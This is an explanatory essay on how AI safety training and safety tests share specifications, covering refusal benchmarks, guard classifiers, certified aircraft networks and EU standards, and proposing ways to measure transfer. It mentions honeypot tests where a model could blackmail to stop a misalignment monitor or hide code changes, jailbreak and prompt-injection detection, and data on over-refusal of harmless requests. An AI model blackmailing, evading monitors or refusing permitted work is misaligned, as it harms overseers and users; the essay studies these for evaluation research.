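# Overlap Between Safety Training Specifications and Safety Evaluation Specifications

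## What does it mean for a safety test to reuse what was trained?

Developers often use the same description of safe behaviour to train an AI system and to test whether the training worked. Suppose they want a chatbot to refuse harmful requests. They list the kinds of request that worry them, such as malware, fraud and invasions of privacy, and train the model on examples of each. Then they collect new requests of the same kinds and count how many the model refuses. A higher count is good evidence about how the model handles the listed harms, but weaker evidence about how it handles others.

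*SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing ways to keep a language model safe through further training, contains a split of this sort. It starts with 330 harmful questions, 30 in each of 11 categories. It uses five questions per category, 55 in all, as training data for the defence, and half of the remaining 275 as the test. The training and test questions are different but cover the same 11 categories. The toolkit grades answers by searching for stock phrases. An answer that contains a listed phrase, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", counts as a refusal, and any other answer counts as a successful attack. The list includes the word "illegal", so under a plain text search a model could explain a crime in full, mention that it is illegal, and pass.

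For anyone who uses a safety score to predict how a model will behave in use, it matters how much of a gain measured this way would also appear on a test that had no part in the training.

### From requirement to specification

Software engineers distinguish between what people want from a system and what they can check about it. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo et al., 2024) applies this distinction to machine learning. A requirement is a broad goal that nobody can measure directly, such as robustness, fairness or harmlessness. A specification is a checkable stand-in for that goal, and it has three parts: a property that the system's behaviour must have, the inputs on which the property must hold, and a way of grading. In the SafeTuneBed split, the property is that the model refuses, the inputs are questions from the 11 categories, and the grader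 is the phrase search.

A trained specification is one that shaped the training data, the reward, or the loss (the quantity that training reduces). A held-out specification is one that influenced neither training nor the choice among trained models.

Each step from requirement to specification leaves something out. HarmBench, a widely used refusal benchmark, is a fixed set of harmful requests used to measure how often a language model declines. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of the HELM Safety leaderboard, shows that the benchmark reduces "harmlessness" to 400 requests in seven subject categories. Of the 398 that the audit kept, 100 concern copyright and 25 concern harassment, so copyright counts four times as much as harassment in a model's score. Two language models grade each answer on a five-point rubric, and the leaderboard averages their scores. The audit counted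 an answer as a pass only if both graders gave it a perfect score, and found a pass rate of 67%. A more lenient cut-off could only have raised that figure, with no change in any model's behaviour. Regulators face the same problem because laws tend to state requirements and leave the specifications to standards bodies.

### The systems in question

Certified networks are the clearest case of a safety test reusing what was trained. Most are image classifiers, and the property usually certified is that the network gives the same label to every image within a small fixed distance of a given one. Certified training builds the network so that a program called the verifier can prove this property around as many images as possible. The main score, certified accuracy, is the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves the property.

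Refusal-trained language models learn from examples or rewards that favour declining harmful requests. The typical side effect is over-refusal, or declining harmless requests. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a successor method that trains on the safety of the output rather than on a yes-or-no decision about the request. The paper still reports results by harm category (illicit, erotic, hateful and sensitive content).

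A guard classifier is a separate model that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Developers commonly train guards on public safety datasets, whose risk categories differ. For example, the guard *GSPR* (2025) was trained on datasets including Aegis, which has 22 risk categories, and SafeRLHF, which has 19. Moving a guard from one dataset to another can therefore change what counts as "unsafe" as well as the prompts.

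Honeypot evaluations place a model that acts on its own, with email or other tools, in a staged scenario where it has a chance to misbehave in pursuit of a goal. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses one in which the model encounters news that a monitoring system able to detect misaligned behaviour will soon go into service, along with information it could use for blackmail to stop this. A second model reads the transcript and flags misconduct. The paper also uses Petri, an automated auditor that improvises many conversations to draw out bad behaviour. Newer staged tests from Anthropic check for less obvious failures, such as an agent altering records or hiding a code change.

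### Degrees of overlap

A safety test can share almost everything with the training set, including the wording of the questions, or almost nothing except the goal.

In the most direct form of reuse, the same items appear in both the training data and the test. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that protectai-v2, a detector of malicious prompts, scored a perfect F1 of 1.000 on a test set that overlaps with public data, but 0.000 on 200 examples from another benchmark, JailbreakBench. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were right.) *GuardNet* attributes the drop to memorisation. But part of the drop may be because protectai-v2 looks for prompt injection, which is text that tries to hijack a model's instructions, and a plainly worded harmful request need not contain any.

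Item overlap includes test items that reword training items as well as those that are identical to them. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) prints a training request to write "a fake news article that spreads false information and causes panic", next to a second training example that differs only in opening with "Compose" instead of "Write". Had the second version been a test item, a search for identical strings would have missed it. *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites earlier research in which paraphrased test items got past this kind of filter. Developers now produce rewordings in bulk. *INSEP* (2026) starts with 1,627 harmful prompts from three public benchmarks, including HarmBench, and expands them to 5,056 by paraphrasing them and translating them back and forth. Its overlap check compares the training prompts with a different benchmark, CatQA, and bars shared prompts.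 A model trained on the expanded pool and then scored on HarmBench would be tested on questions it had already seen in other words.

Training and test may also use the same scenario template. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic generated tens of thousands of scenarios similar in structure to its honeypot evaluations. Each gives the assistant a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it. The names, companies and temptations vary, but the plot stays the same. A warning from *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from experience, applies here: if the training tasks demonstrate the test procedure, improvement may reflect reuse of the template.

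The inputs can also be new in every respect except the property they test. Certified training works this way by design, with new images and the same rule about distance. *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2023) discusses a test in which changing "Mary" to "Maria" should not change a sentence's predicted sentiment. A model can be trained on some swaps of personal names and tested on others. The test suite used in the paper does not check whether the model also ignores a change in an organisation's name, though that would be an equally fair test.

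Refusal training and refusal tests usually share a list of harm categories. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes JailbreakBench as sorting its harmful behaviours into ten groups that follow OpenAI's usage policies, and another benchmark, HEx-PHI, as taking its 11 categories from common usage policies. Developers train their models to enforce those same policies, so the shared categories are probably not a coincidence. Some papers acknowledge the overlap. *HARC* (2026) states that one of its training sets "overlaps in topic but not in exact prompt" with the attack benchmarks. Wu and colleagues compared their 250 training requests with HarmBench and found no shared text, even after removing punctuation and capitals. They did find related intents when they compared the requests by meaning, and they decline to call the two sets independent.

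Template, property and category overlap are all forms of property overlap, because the test cases are new but test the same property the model was trained on.

Grader overlap can occur alongside the other kinds of overlap. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) sampled 64 answers from a model to each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get past a model's refusals). Three guard classifiers labeled each answer harmful or safe by majority vote. The study kept the prompts that sometimes succeeded and trained the model on an answer to each that the vote had labeled safe. The same three classifiers, again by majority vote, then scored the safety tests. If two of them miss the same style of harmful answer, such answers can enter the training data as safe examples, and the tests will also count them as safe. The results don't prove that this happened,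 but the tests could not have revealed it. One of the three test sets also comes from WildJailbreak, the same collection as the training prompts.

At the far end, training and test share only the requirement. Besides the honeypot lookalikes, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, and on documents about the constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character it wants its Claude models to have. They then ran the honeypot evaluations, where the model itself has the tools and faces the temptation. An improvement there is transfer, a gain on a held-out specification caused by training on something else. With so little overlap, however, a null result is hard to interpret. GDPevo makes this point about agents, whose failure to improve on unrelated tasks may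 mean only that the training contained nothing useful for those tasks.

### What an ordinary split removes

The standard precaution in machine learning is to shuffle a dataset, train on one part and test on the other. This keeps identical items out of the test but leaves almost all other overlap in place, because shuffling is meant to make the two parts alike and gives them the same authors, templates, categories and labelling rules.

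*Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) measured the similarity of requests within AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts that many projects use for training, testing or both. Over 45% were near-identical to another request in the set, at a similarity threshold of 0.95. Splitting AdvBench at random will therefore put close copies of the same request in both the training and test sets.

Researchers can see how much overlap remains by holding out something larger than individual items, such as a whole dataset. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests classifiers of malicious prompts this way, measuring them by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random benign one. A simple classifier reading the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.997 on an ordinary held-out test. On a dataset absent from training, it reached 0.912, so the number of wrongly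 ordered pairs rose from 3 in a thousand to 88.

Luz de Araujo and Roth held out behaviours instead of datasets. They used suites of small tests for three language tasks. The suites group tests by behaviour, such as giving the same output despite typing errors, and group behaviours into broader classes, such as robustness. They trained models on a mixture of ordinary data and suite data, then scored them on new cases of the trained behaviours, on behaviours left out of training, and on whole classes left out of training. The scores below, out of 100, combine the pass rate on the suite with accuracy on ordinary data.

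| Task | No suite training | New cases of trained behaviours | Held-out behaviours | Held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 72.9 | 94.2 | 91.0 | 80.1 |
| Paraphrase detection | 74.7 | 94.0 | 77.9 | 72.6 |
| Reading comprehension | 67.6 | 91.4 | 66.5 | 64.4 |

An ordinary split would produce only the column for trained behaviours, where all three tasks gain about 20 points or more. On held-out classes, sentiment analysis keeps roughly a third of its gain, and the other two tasks end slightly below where they started. These were BERT models, tiny by present standards, so the numbers can't be used to predict how well a current model transfers. The method still applies, as does the finding that three tasks with nearly identical scores on a conventional test can differ considerably in how much they improve in general.

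The evidence for guard classifiers is suggestive but harder to interpret. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that Qwen3Guard-8B performed best on 1,300 prompts from published datasets, with 91.0% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on 145 prompts written for the study. The new prompts hide harmful requests inside professional-sounding contexts, while the public ones tend to be blunt. The new prompts may simply be harder, so it is unclear how much of the 57-point drop comes from the model's familiarity with the public datasets.

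A safety test can reuse what was trained without anyone cheating. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) distinguish training on test data, which is widely condemned, from training on the test task, which means using knowledge of the evaluation to decide what to train on. They regard the latter as acceptable or at least unavoidable, but show that it still distorts comparisons between models. Across 56 language models, those trained after November 2023 beat older ones with equal training compute by 7 points on a test of general knowledge and 19 on one of school mathematics. After every model received the same additional training for each task, they found no significant difference. These tests measure capability rather than safety, but refusal training aimed at the categories of a known benchmark also uses knowledge of the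 evaluation to decide what to train on.

### Overlap is not overfitting

Roth and colleagues name a related problem, specification overfitting, which occurs when an attempt to improve one specification raises the score on that metric but lowers performance on the main task or on other specifications. Specification overfitting therefore requires a drop in performance somewhere, whereas overlap describes only how a test relates to the training and can inflate a score without harming anything. For example, a model that has learned to refuse 11 kinds of request, and otherwise behaves as before, has become slightly safer, but its benchmark score overstates the improvement.

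In an extreme case from Luz de Araujo and Roth's experiments, a reading-comprehension model whose final round of training used only the test suite kept passing the suite's tests, but its share of exactly correct answers on ordinary questions fell from 84.6% to 3.8%. Gupta and colleagues' work involves both overlap and overfitting. Training Llama-3-8B on the hardest jailbreak prompts cut the jailbreak success rate from 11.5% to 2.1% on a test that shares its graders and source with the training data. During the same training, refusals of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks rose from 22.4% to 83.8%. The overlap is a reason to doubt the size of the safety gain, and the over-refusal would be a drawback even if the gain were entirely real.

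To see how researchers handle such risks, Roth and colleagues surveyed 74 highly cited papers, published between 2018 and mid-2023, that measure a specification of robustness, fairness or some particular capability. Sixty-two of them also try to improve the metric they measure. In 35 of those 62, at least one method targets the metric directly, for instance by including it in the loss or by drawing training examples from the same pool as the test examples. Forty-eight of the 74 check the effect on other metrics, including 46 of the 62. Fifty-nine of the 74 give no advice on using the metric to develop a system, and only one of the other 15 gives advice that Roth and colleagues class as concrete.

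The sample favors influential work and stops before most of the current research on refusal and honeypots, so the proportions may have changed. The count of 48 papers that guard against overlap is also generous, because it includes any paper that reported a second specification, even if training had also used that one. Roth and colleagues recommend a stricter practice, which is to keep whole metrics out of training and use them only for testing.

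## Is it wrong to test a system on the property it was trained to have?

Keeping whole metrics out of training, as Roth and colleagues recommend, has a drawback. If a property is worth having, developers should train for it and then check whether the training worked. An engineer who designs brakes to stop a car within 40 metres tests them by measuring the stopping distance, and a buyer would expect the test report to include that measurement.

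Another reason to train a neural network on the property is that it can't learn some properties from ordinary data at all. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) gives the example of robustness, which concerns every input close to a given one. Almost none of those inputs appear in any dataset, so someone has to write the property down and train for it, as developers do to obtain robustness certificates. Testing afterwards is still useful because the training objective can differ from the property being tested. The paper cites cases where this happened even for simple robustness.

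This defence holds completely if the specification matches the requirement exactly. Aircraft collision avoidance comes closer to this than most uses of AI do.

### A proof about two aircraft

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes measurements of another aircraft, the intruder, and recommends a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of over 2 GB. That is a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks, totaling under 3 MB, to replace the table. Each network handles one combination of the previous advice and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. It scores every action, and the system recommends the one with the lowest score.

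Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten formal properties of these networks with a verifier of the same name. One of them, the head-on property, concerns an intruder that is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. It requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the lowest score when all of these conditions hold:

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
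| Direction of the intruder | within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead |
| Intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own | at least 3.10 radians (3.14 is exactly opposite) |
| Own speed | at least 980 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | at least 960 feet per second |

The property applies to 42 of the 45 networks. The other three cover cases where the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and vertical separation will last another minute or more, so flying straight on may be reasonable.

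Earlier certification work ran 1.5 million simulated encounters, which did not test what happens between the simulated points. Reluplex instead searches for a counterexample, meaning an input that meets all the conditions and still gets the wrong advice, and will find one if it exists, given enough time. After just under eight hours of computing, it had shown that none of the 42 networks has one. Reusing test items usually raises the worry that a network has memorised them, but that doesn't apply here because the proof covers every point in the region.

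The region is small, though. At these speeds the aircraft close at more than 1,900 feet per second and pass each other in under a second. A strong turn changes the heading by only three degrees per second, so useful advice has to come earlier, when the aircraft are farther apart than the property covers. The property's heading range is also asymmetric. Headings run from −3.14 to 3.14 radians, and the property covers an intruder at 3.12 but not its mirror image at −3.12.

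Even inside the region, the proof shows only that the network won't advise "clear of conflict", so a network that advised turning into the intruder's path would also satisfy the property. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their program uses rounded arithmetic, so its proofs are not strictly guaranteed. They leave for future work the question of whether following the networks' advice avoids collisions. Cordeiro and colleagues add that verifiers check a translated copy of a network, which can differ from the one that runs.

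A failed check provides the best case for same-property testing. When vertical separation is large and the previous advice was "weak left", the network should either repeat that advice or give the all-clear, at least for intruders in a certain region behind the aircraft. Reluplex found an input in that region where the network did neither and disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown signs of the discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network. This was a narrow fault, of the kind Anthropic distinguishes from broad failures, and the obvious way to test the retraining is to run the same check again. A proof would show that the fault was gone from the whole region. Rerunning the other nine checks would also make sense, in case the retraining had broken something else, but they couldn't show whether the original fault was fixed.

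### The objection, one premise at a time

The objection to testing a system on the property it was trained to have rests on the claim that a specification is only a proxy for the requirement. Training on the specification rewards any behaviour that satisfies it, including behaviour that does not help meet the requirement. A high score is therefore weaker evidence that the system meets the requirement than the same score would be without that training.

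Specifications are proxies, but the gap between a specification and its aim can be tiny. In the "weak left" case, the aim was for the network to give sensible advice in one region, and the specification nearly restates that aim. The gap is much wider when 400 requests stand in for harmlessness. Image robustness falls somewhere in between. As Cordeiro and colleagues explain, nobody has a mathematical definition of the images a classifier will receive in use, so specifications usually cover small regions around known examples instead.

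A proxy can also be too strict. Another of the ten properties requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 of the 36 networks it checked for this property. Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. Training the violations away would have improved the test results with no clear gain in safety.

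The second premise, that training exploits the gap, depends on what else the training rewards. Suppose a developer trained the aircraft networks only on the ten properties. A network that never advised "clear of conflict" would satisfy the head-on property, but it would also give unnecessary alerts, which ACAS Xu is supposed to minimize. Going by the formal definitions, the other properties would do little to prevent this. They require "clear of conflict" to be the top-ranked advisory for some inputs in only two of the 45 networks. The other 43 could pass every check that applies to them without ever advising "clear of conflict", much as a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a refusal benchmark.

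The real networks were trained to imitate the entire table, including the all-clears, so this shortcut would have lowered their accuracy in training. The ten properties test only a small part of what these networks were trained to do, and passing is good evidence that they copied the table well. Passing would be much weaker evidence for networks trained only to satisfy those ten properties. Similarly, in Luz de Araujo and Roth's experiments, a reading-comprehension model's performance on ordinary questions collapsed after a round of training on the test suite alone.

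Training systems on the property being tested can weaken the evidence a test provides without eliminating it, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose half of all candidate systems meet the requirement, and 90% of those pass the test, as do 30% of the rest. A pass then raises the chance that a system meets the requirement from 50% to 75%. Now suppose developers train every candidate on the specification. The share that meet the requirement rises to 60%, and 99% of those pass, but so do 80% of the rest. The chance that a passing system meets the requirement is now 65%, even though the systems are safer on average.

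The most important number is the share of inadequate systems that pass the test. If the specification is the same as the requirement and the test is exhaustive, no inadequate system passes, however it was trained, and the objection to testing on a trained property fails. If either condition fails, training can increase that share, and evaluators can't tell by how much from the score on the trained property.

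### When the law rewards the proxy

Developers mostly choose their own specifications and can drop a bad one. The EU's AI Act makes some specifications harder to ignore by giving them legal weight, through a process that Roth and colleagues describe. The European Commission asks standards bodies to write technical standards for the Act's broad requirements. Once the EU's Official Journal lists one of these "harmonised standards", the law presumes that a system that meets it also meets the corresponding requirements, though someone can still rebut this by showing that the system falls short. A provider that meets a requirement in some other way has to demonstrate compliance itself. The safest commercial choice is therefore to build towards the standard, including any metric it contains.

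For some products, standards also determine who does the checking. Certain EU product laws let manufacturers who apply harmonised standards skip an outside assessment. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, allows this for a product containing high-risk AI only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards, or fallback specifications from the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements for such systems. (High-risk AI includes systems used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.)

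Very little of this is in effect yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023. The standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed the original April 2025 deadline and then the extended August 2025 one. The amending regulation cites the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, which now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

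By October 2026 the Act had one harmonised standard, EN 18286, which the Official Journal listed on 14 October, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, so it concerns how a company runs its development work. The standards most likely to contain tests of a system's behaviour are still being drafted. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) shows that the drafting process has also raised concern.

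Standards for general-purpose models, which include the large language models behind chatbots, are further behind. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any. It refers developers to a code of practice, but following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity. No one can yet gain that presumption by training a chatbot to pass a harmonised safety test, so the concern is about future standards.

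Roth and colleagues identify two unstated assumptions behind the scheme. The first is that every requirement has at least one metric that can accurately measure whether a system meets it. The second is that adapting a failing system until it passes won't harm its overall performance. The Act offers no guidance on how to adapt the system, and a fix can cause new problems, such as the over-refusal that came with Gupta and colleagues' jailbreak training.

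The best reply is that under the law, as the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act* restates it, the presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". Meeting a standard that covers one aspect of robustness therefore creates a presumption for that aspect alone. A standard also doesn't have to be a metric, as EN 18286 shows. Finally, the Act requires both accuracy and robustness, among other things, so a provider that ruined a system's accuracy to pass a robustness test would fail the accuracy requirement.

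This answers the second assumption fairly well, at least where another requirement covers the damage. It answers the first less well. Anyone who believes that a standard measures robustness badly has to rebut the presumption, and can't do so with results from the standard's own test. They would need results from tests that the provider didn't build towards, so the legal safeguard depends on somebody running such tests.

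### What a claim has to say

Testing a system on the property it was trained to have can support a claim that stays within the specification. The claim should name the property, the inputs and the grader, and disclose that training targeted that property. For the aircraft networks, the evidence supports saying that none of the 42 advises "clear of conflict" anywhere within the five stated ranges, allowing for rounding error, but not that they handle head-on encounters safely. Likewise, a developer could report that a chatbot refuses 95% of new requests in the 11 categories it was trained on, as judged by a phrase search, but couldn't conclude from this that the chatbot is harmless.

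A developer making the broader claim also has to give a reason to think few systems could pass the test and still fail the requirement. For a retrained aircraft network, the reason might be that the verifier covers the whole region and engineers agree on the right advice there. No such argument is available for harmlessness, so the support has to come from tests that were not used in training.

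## How can the effect of reuse be separated from real improvement?

Developers can use a test kept out of training to see how much of a safety gain carries over, as long as they measure the gain the same way on the trained and held-out specifications. They score a model on both specifications, train it on one, and score it on both again. The gain on each specification is the trained model's score minus the starting model's. If the score is a violation rate, the gain is the drop in percentage points.

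Two figures summarise the comparison:

- Transfer ratio = mean gain on held-out specifications ÷ mean gain on trained specifications
- Reuse share = 1 − transfer ratio

Both are accounting definitions adopted here for convenience. They aren't standard terms, and they describe scores rather than anything inside the model.

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to refuse requests that invade someone's privacy and keeps a test about fraud out of training. Violations fall from 40% to 5% on the privacy test and from 42% to 30% on the fraud test. The gains are 35 and 12 points, so the transfer ratio is 12/35, or 0.34, and the reuse share is 0.66.

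The same calculation works on proportions. Training removed 87.5% of the privacy violations (35/40) and 28.6% of the fraud violations (12/42), which gives a transfer ratio of 0.33. The two versions give similar ratios because the starting rates were close. If fraud violations had fallen from 15% to 3%, the gain would still be 12 points and the ratio based on points would still be 0.34, but training would have removed 80% of the violations and the proportional ratio would be 0.91. Neither version is the correct one, so developers should also publish the four raw percentages.

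With a reuse share of 0.66, anyone who used the 35-point gain to predict the gain on fraud would have expected about three times the actual gain. This doesn't make two-thirds of the improvement fake, since the chatbot does refuse more privacy-invading requests. The share goes above 1 if the held-out score gets worse and below 0 if it improves more than the trained one. If the trained gain is close to zero, the share is meaningless.

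The scores of Luz de Araujo and Roth's mixed-data models, which also count accuracy on ordinary data, yield these transfer ratios:

| Task | Held-out behaviours | Held-out classes | Held-out test types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.85 | 0.34 | −0.05 |
| Paraphrase detection | 0.17 | −0.11 | 0.03 |
| Reading comprehension | −0.04 | −0.13 | −0.19 |

A test type specifies whether an answer should match a fixed label, stay the same after an edit, or shift in a stated direction.

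The transfer ratio for sentiment ranges from 0.85 to roughly zero depending on what the researchers held out, so a ratio means little without a description of the held-out tests. The ratio also depends on the training method. When Luz de Araujo and Roth tripled dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, the sentiment ratio for held-out classes rose to 0.51, while the reading comprehension ratio fell to −0.22.

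Further training of almost any kind can change how often a model refuses, so a copy of the starting model trained for just as long on unrelated material is a better baseline than the starting model itself.

Researchers also need to know what the starting model has already seen, which outsiders usually don't. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report that most language models have no public figures on the overlap between their training and test data, and that third parties can't measure it without access to the training data. Even with test items removed, training data can still be tailored to a benchmark. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes choosing general training text to resemble certain benchmarks, with the test items taken out. The resulting models matched ordinary ones with 35–55% of the computing, though aiming at standard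 benchmarks reduced their broader capabilities. A later researcher could easily mistake one of those benchmarks for a held-out test.

### Building the comparison

In the simplest design, developers train on every property except one, test on the one they left out, and repeat until they have left out each property once. This makes good use of a fixed list of properties, but it needs a training run for each. Luz de Araujo and Roth's paraphrase suite, for example, would need more than 50 runs if each behaviour it covers were treated as a property. Developers also have to keep the left-out property out of the data they use to choose training settings.

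Leaving a single property out of training can produce surprisingly bad results when a similar-looking property calls for the opposite answer. The paraphrase suite includes the questions "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?", which mean the same thing. It also includes "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" and "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?", which differ in meaning. A model trained on only one kind can learn to give the same answer to every pair with that sentence pattern, and will then get the other kind wrong. Leaving out the whole class removes both kinds, and the model may then do better on them. Refusal training carries the same risk, because harmful and harmless requests often share wording.

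A cross-specification table contains more information. Developers train a separate model on each property and test every model on all of them. Here is an invented table for two properties, showing gains in percentage points:

| | Privacy test | Fraud test |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on privacy | 30 | 20 |
| Trained on fraud | 12 | 44 |

The trained gains (30 and 44) average 37 points and the held-out gains (20 and 12) average 16, so the transfer ratio is 0.43 and the reuse share is 0.57. The table also shows that privacy training helped more with fraud than fraud training helped with privacy, which cannot be seen from the ratio alone. Researchers have built real tables of this kind for certified networks.

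Comparing results within a row of such a table can be misleading. The privacy-trained model gained 10 points more on its own property than on the other, and the fraud-trained model gained 32 points more. But the fraud test may be easier to improve on, which would shrink the first gap and widen the second.

The crossover contrast avoids this by comparing models that took the same test. Matched training beat mismatched training by 18 points (30 − 12) on the privacy test and by 24 points (44 − 20) on the fraud test. The contrast is the average of these two differences, 21 points.

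Some algebra shows why differences in difficulty cancel. Suppose each gain is the sum of *t*, the general effectiveness of the training set, *d*, how easily scores on the test improve, and *m*, a bonus that applies only when training and test match. With P for privacy and F for fraud, the contrast is:

½ [(*t*<sub>P</sub> + *d*<sub>P</sub> + *m*) − (*t*<sub>F</sub> + *d*<sub>P</sub>) + (*t*<sub>F</sub> + *d*<sub>F</sub> + *m*) − (*t*<sub>P</sub> + *d*<sub>F</sub>)] = *m*

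Everything cancels except the bonus for matching. Dividing that bonus by the mean trained gain (21/37) gives 0.57 again, so in a complete table the reuse share is the fraction of the average trained gain that depends on the match. This assumes that the three parts add together, which they stop doing when a score nears its limit.

### What can distort the ratio

Held-out tests are often harder than trained ones, which was the problem with the guard classifier whose accuracy fell by 57 points on newly written prompts. Comparing gains instead of final scores helps, but a harder test may also be harder to improve on. Training another copy of the model directly on the held-out property, with the same amount of data, controls for this. For example, a 12-point gain on fraud from privacy training is most of what was available if direct training on fraud gains 15 points, but less than a third of it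 if direct training gains 40.

Violation rates can't fall below zero, which can also distort the transfer ratio. A held-out test that starts at 3% violations can improve by at most 3 points, so if the trained test improves by 35 points, the ratio can't exceed 0.09. If the trained test reaches zero violations early, further training may keep improving the held-out score, raising the ratio because the trained gain can no longer grow. Developers can avoid both problems by choosing tests with similar starting violation rates, well away from 0% and 100%.

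Altered test questions can fail to detect a slight improvement if a model would score about zero anyway. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on text that included copies of a 5,000-problem mathematics test. With about 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero. The reuse share was therefore about 1, and the high scores were clearly due to memorisation. But models this small also scored about zero when trained without any copies, so the altered problems couldn't have revealed a slight improvement in mathematical ability.

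A finer measure can detect changes below the floor. Schaeffer and colleagues later trained their models further on the test's official training problems, then measured the probability the models assigned to the correct solutions to altered problems. This probability rose in 14 of 17 conditions. For safety tests, the equivalent might be the probability a model assigns to a refusal, rather than a count of refusals.

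A change of grader can create or erase a gain without any change in the model. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used evaluation program was marking about 30% of the mathematics test's own reference solutions as wrong. A team that scored its starting model before the bug was fixed and its trained model afterwards would have seen an improvement that training did not cause. A team can control for this by running both models on all the tests with one unchanged grader, then repeating the scoring with a second grader that had no role in training. Other settings need to stay fixed too. Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1, which makes a model's word choices more random, roughly halved the scores of models that had seen few copies of the test but cut the scores of heavily exposed models by a factor of up to 40.

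The measured transfer ratio also varies by chance. Suppose the fraud test in the first example has 100 prompts. If the two measurements are treated as independent, a 95% confidence interval for the 12-point gain runs from about −1 to 25, so the transfer ratio could be anywhere from zero to 0.7, even if the trained gain is treated as exact. With 1,000 prompts, the range narrows to about 0.2 to 0.5. Giving both models the same prompts and comparing their results prompt by prompt usually narrows it further. But 1,000 prompts about fraud still test only one held-out property, and a claim about transfer in general requires testing several.

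More prompts also can't remove the randomness of training. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compares 16 models, made by post-training four base models from one recipe with four random seeds each. Pairs that shared only their initial weights, or only the order of their training data, were about as similar as pairs that shared neither. Fixing one of these would therefore not make a single run representative. Developers need to repeat the training with different seeds and report how much the ratio varies between runs.

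### When refusing everything looks like transfer

Over-refusal is the most awkward problem for this kind of accounting because it looks like success. A useless chatbot that refuses everything passes even the tests on properties its developers never thought of. In the first example, its violations would fall from 40% to 0% on the privacy test and from 42% to 0% on the fraud test, giving an apparently perfect transfer ratio of 1.05.

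Milder cases are harder to spot. The original 12-point gain on fraud means refusals of harmful requests rose from 58% to 70%. Suppose the developer also collects harmless requests that resemble the fraudulent ones, such as a bank clerk asking how to recognise a forged cheque, and finds that refusals of these rose from 10% to 22%. The gap between the two refusal rates was 48 points both before and after training. These figures provide no evidence that the chatbot has become better at recognising fraud, and general reluctance to answer could explain the whole gain.

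The crossover contrast doesn't prevent general reluctance to answer from being counted as improvement. If privacy training and fraud training both make a model more reluctant to answer anything, the extra refusals count towards the general effectiveness of each training set. They cancel out of the contrast but still inflate the held-out gains, so the transfer ratio looks better than it should.

Every refusal test therefore needs a closely matched set of harmless requests. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, added safety-related keywords to harmless instructions and found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused between 33% and 100% of them, depending on the number and position of the keywords. A set of harmless requests about cooking and holidays would have missed this. The harmless requests should also come from the same sources as the harmful ones. Luz de Araujo and Roth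 trained a sentiment model only on tests that compare its answers before and after an edit, and a model can pass many of these by always giving the same answer. The trained model labelled 95% of ordinary film-review sentences negative, when 47% were. On the suite's labelled examples, it called 0.3% negative, when 43% were. Someone who checked only one of these sources would have misjudged what the model had learned.

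Subtracting one refusal rate from the other is a rough correction, since a general change in reluctance doesn't always move both rates by the same number of points. For guard classifiers that output a numerical score, researchers can do better by setting each version's threshold so that the old and new versions flag the same percentage of harmless prompts, then comparing how many harmful prompts each one catches. Most chatbots have no such threshold, so the best option is to report both refusal rates and count a held-out gain as transfer only if refusals of the harmless lookalikes stay roughly the same.

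### Giving every model the same preparation

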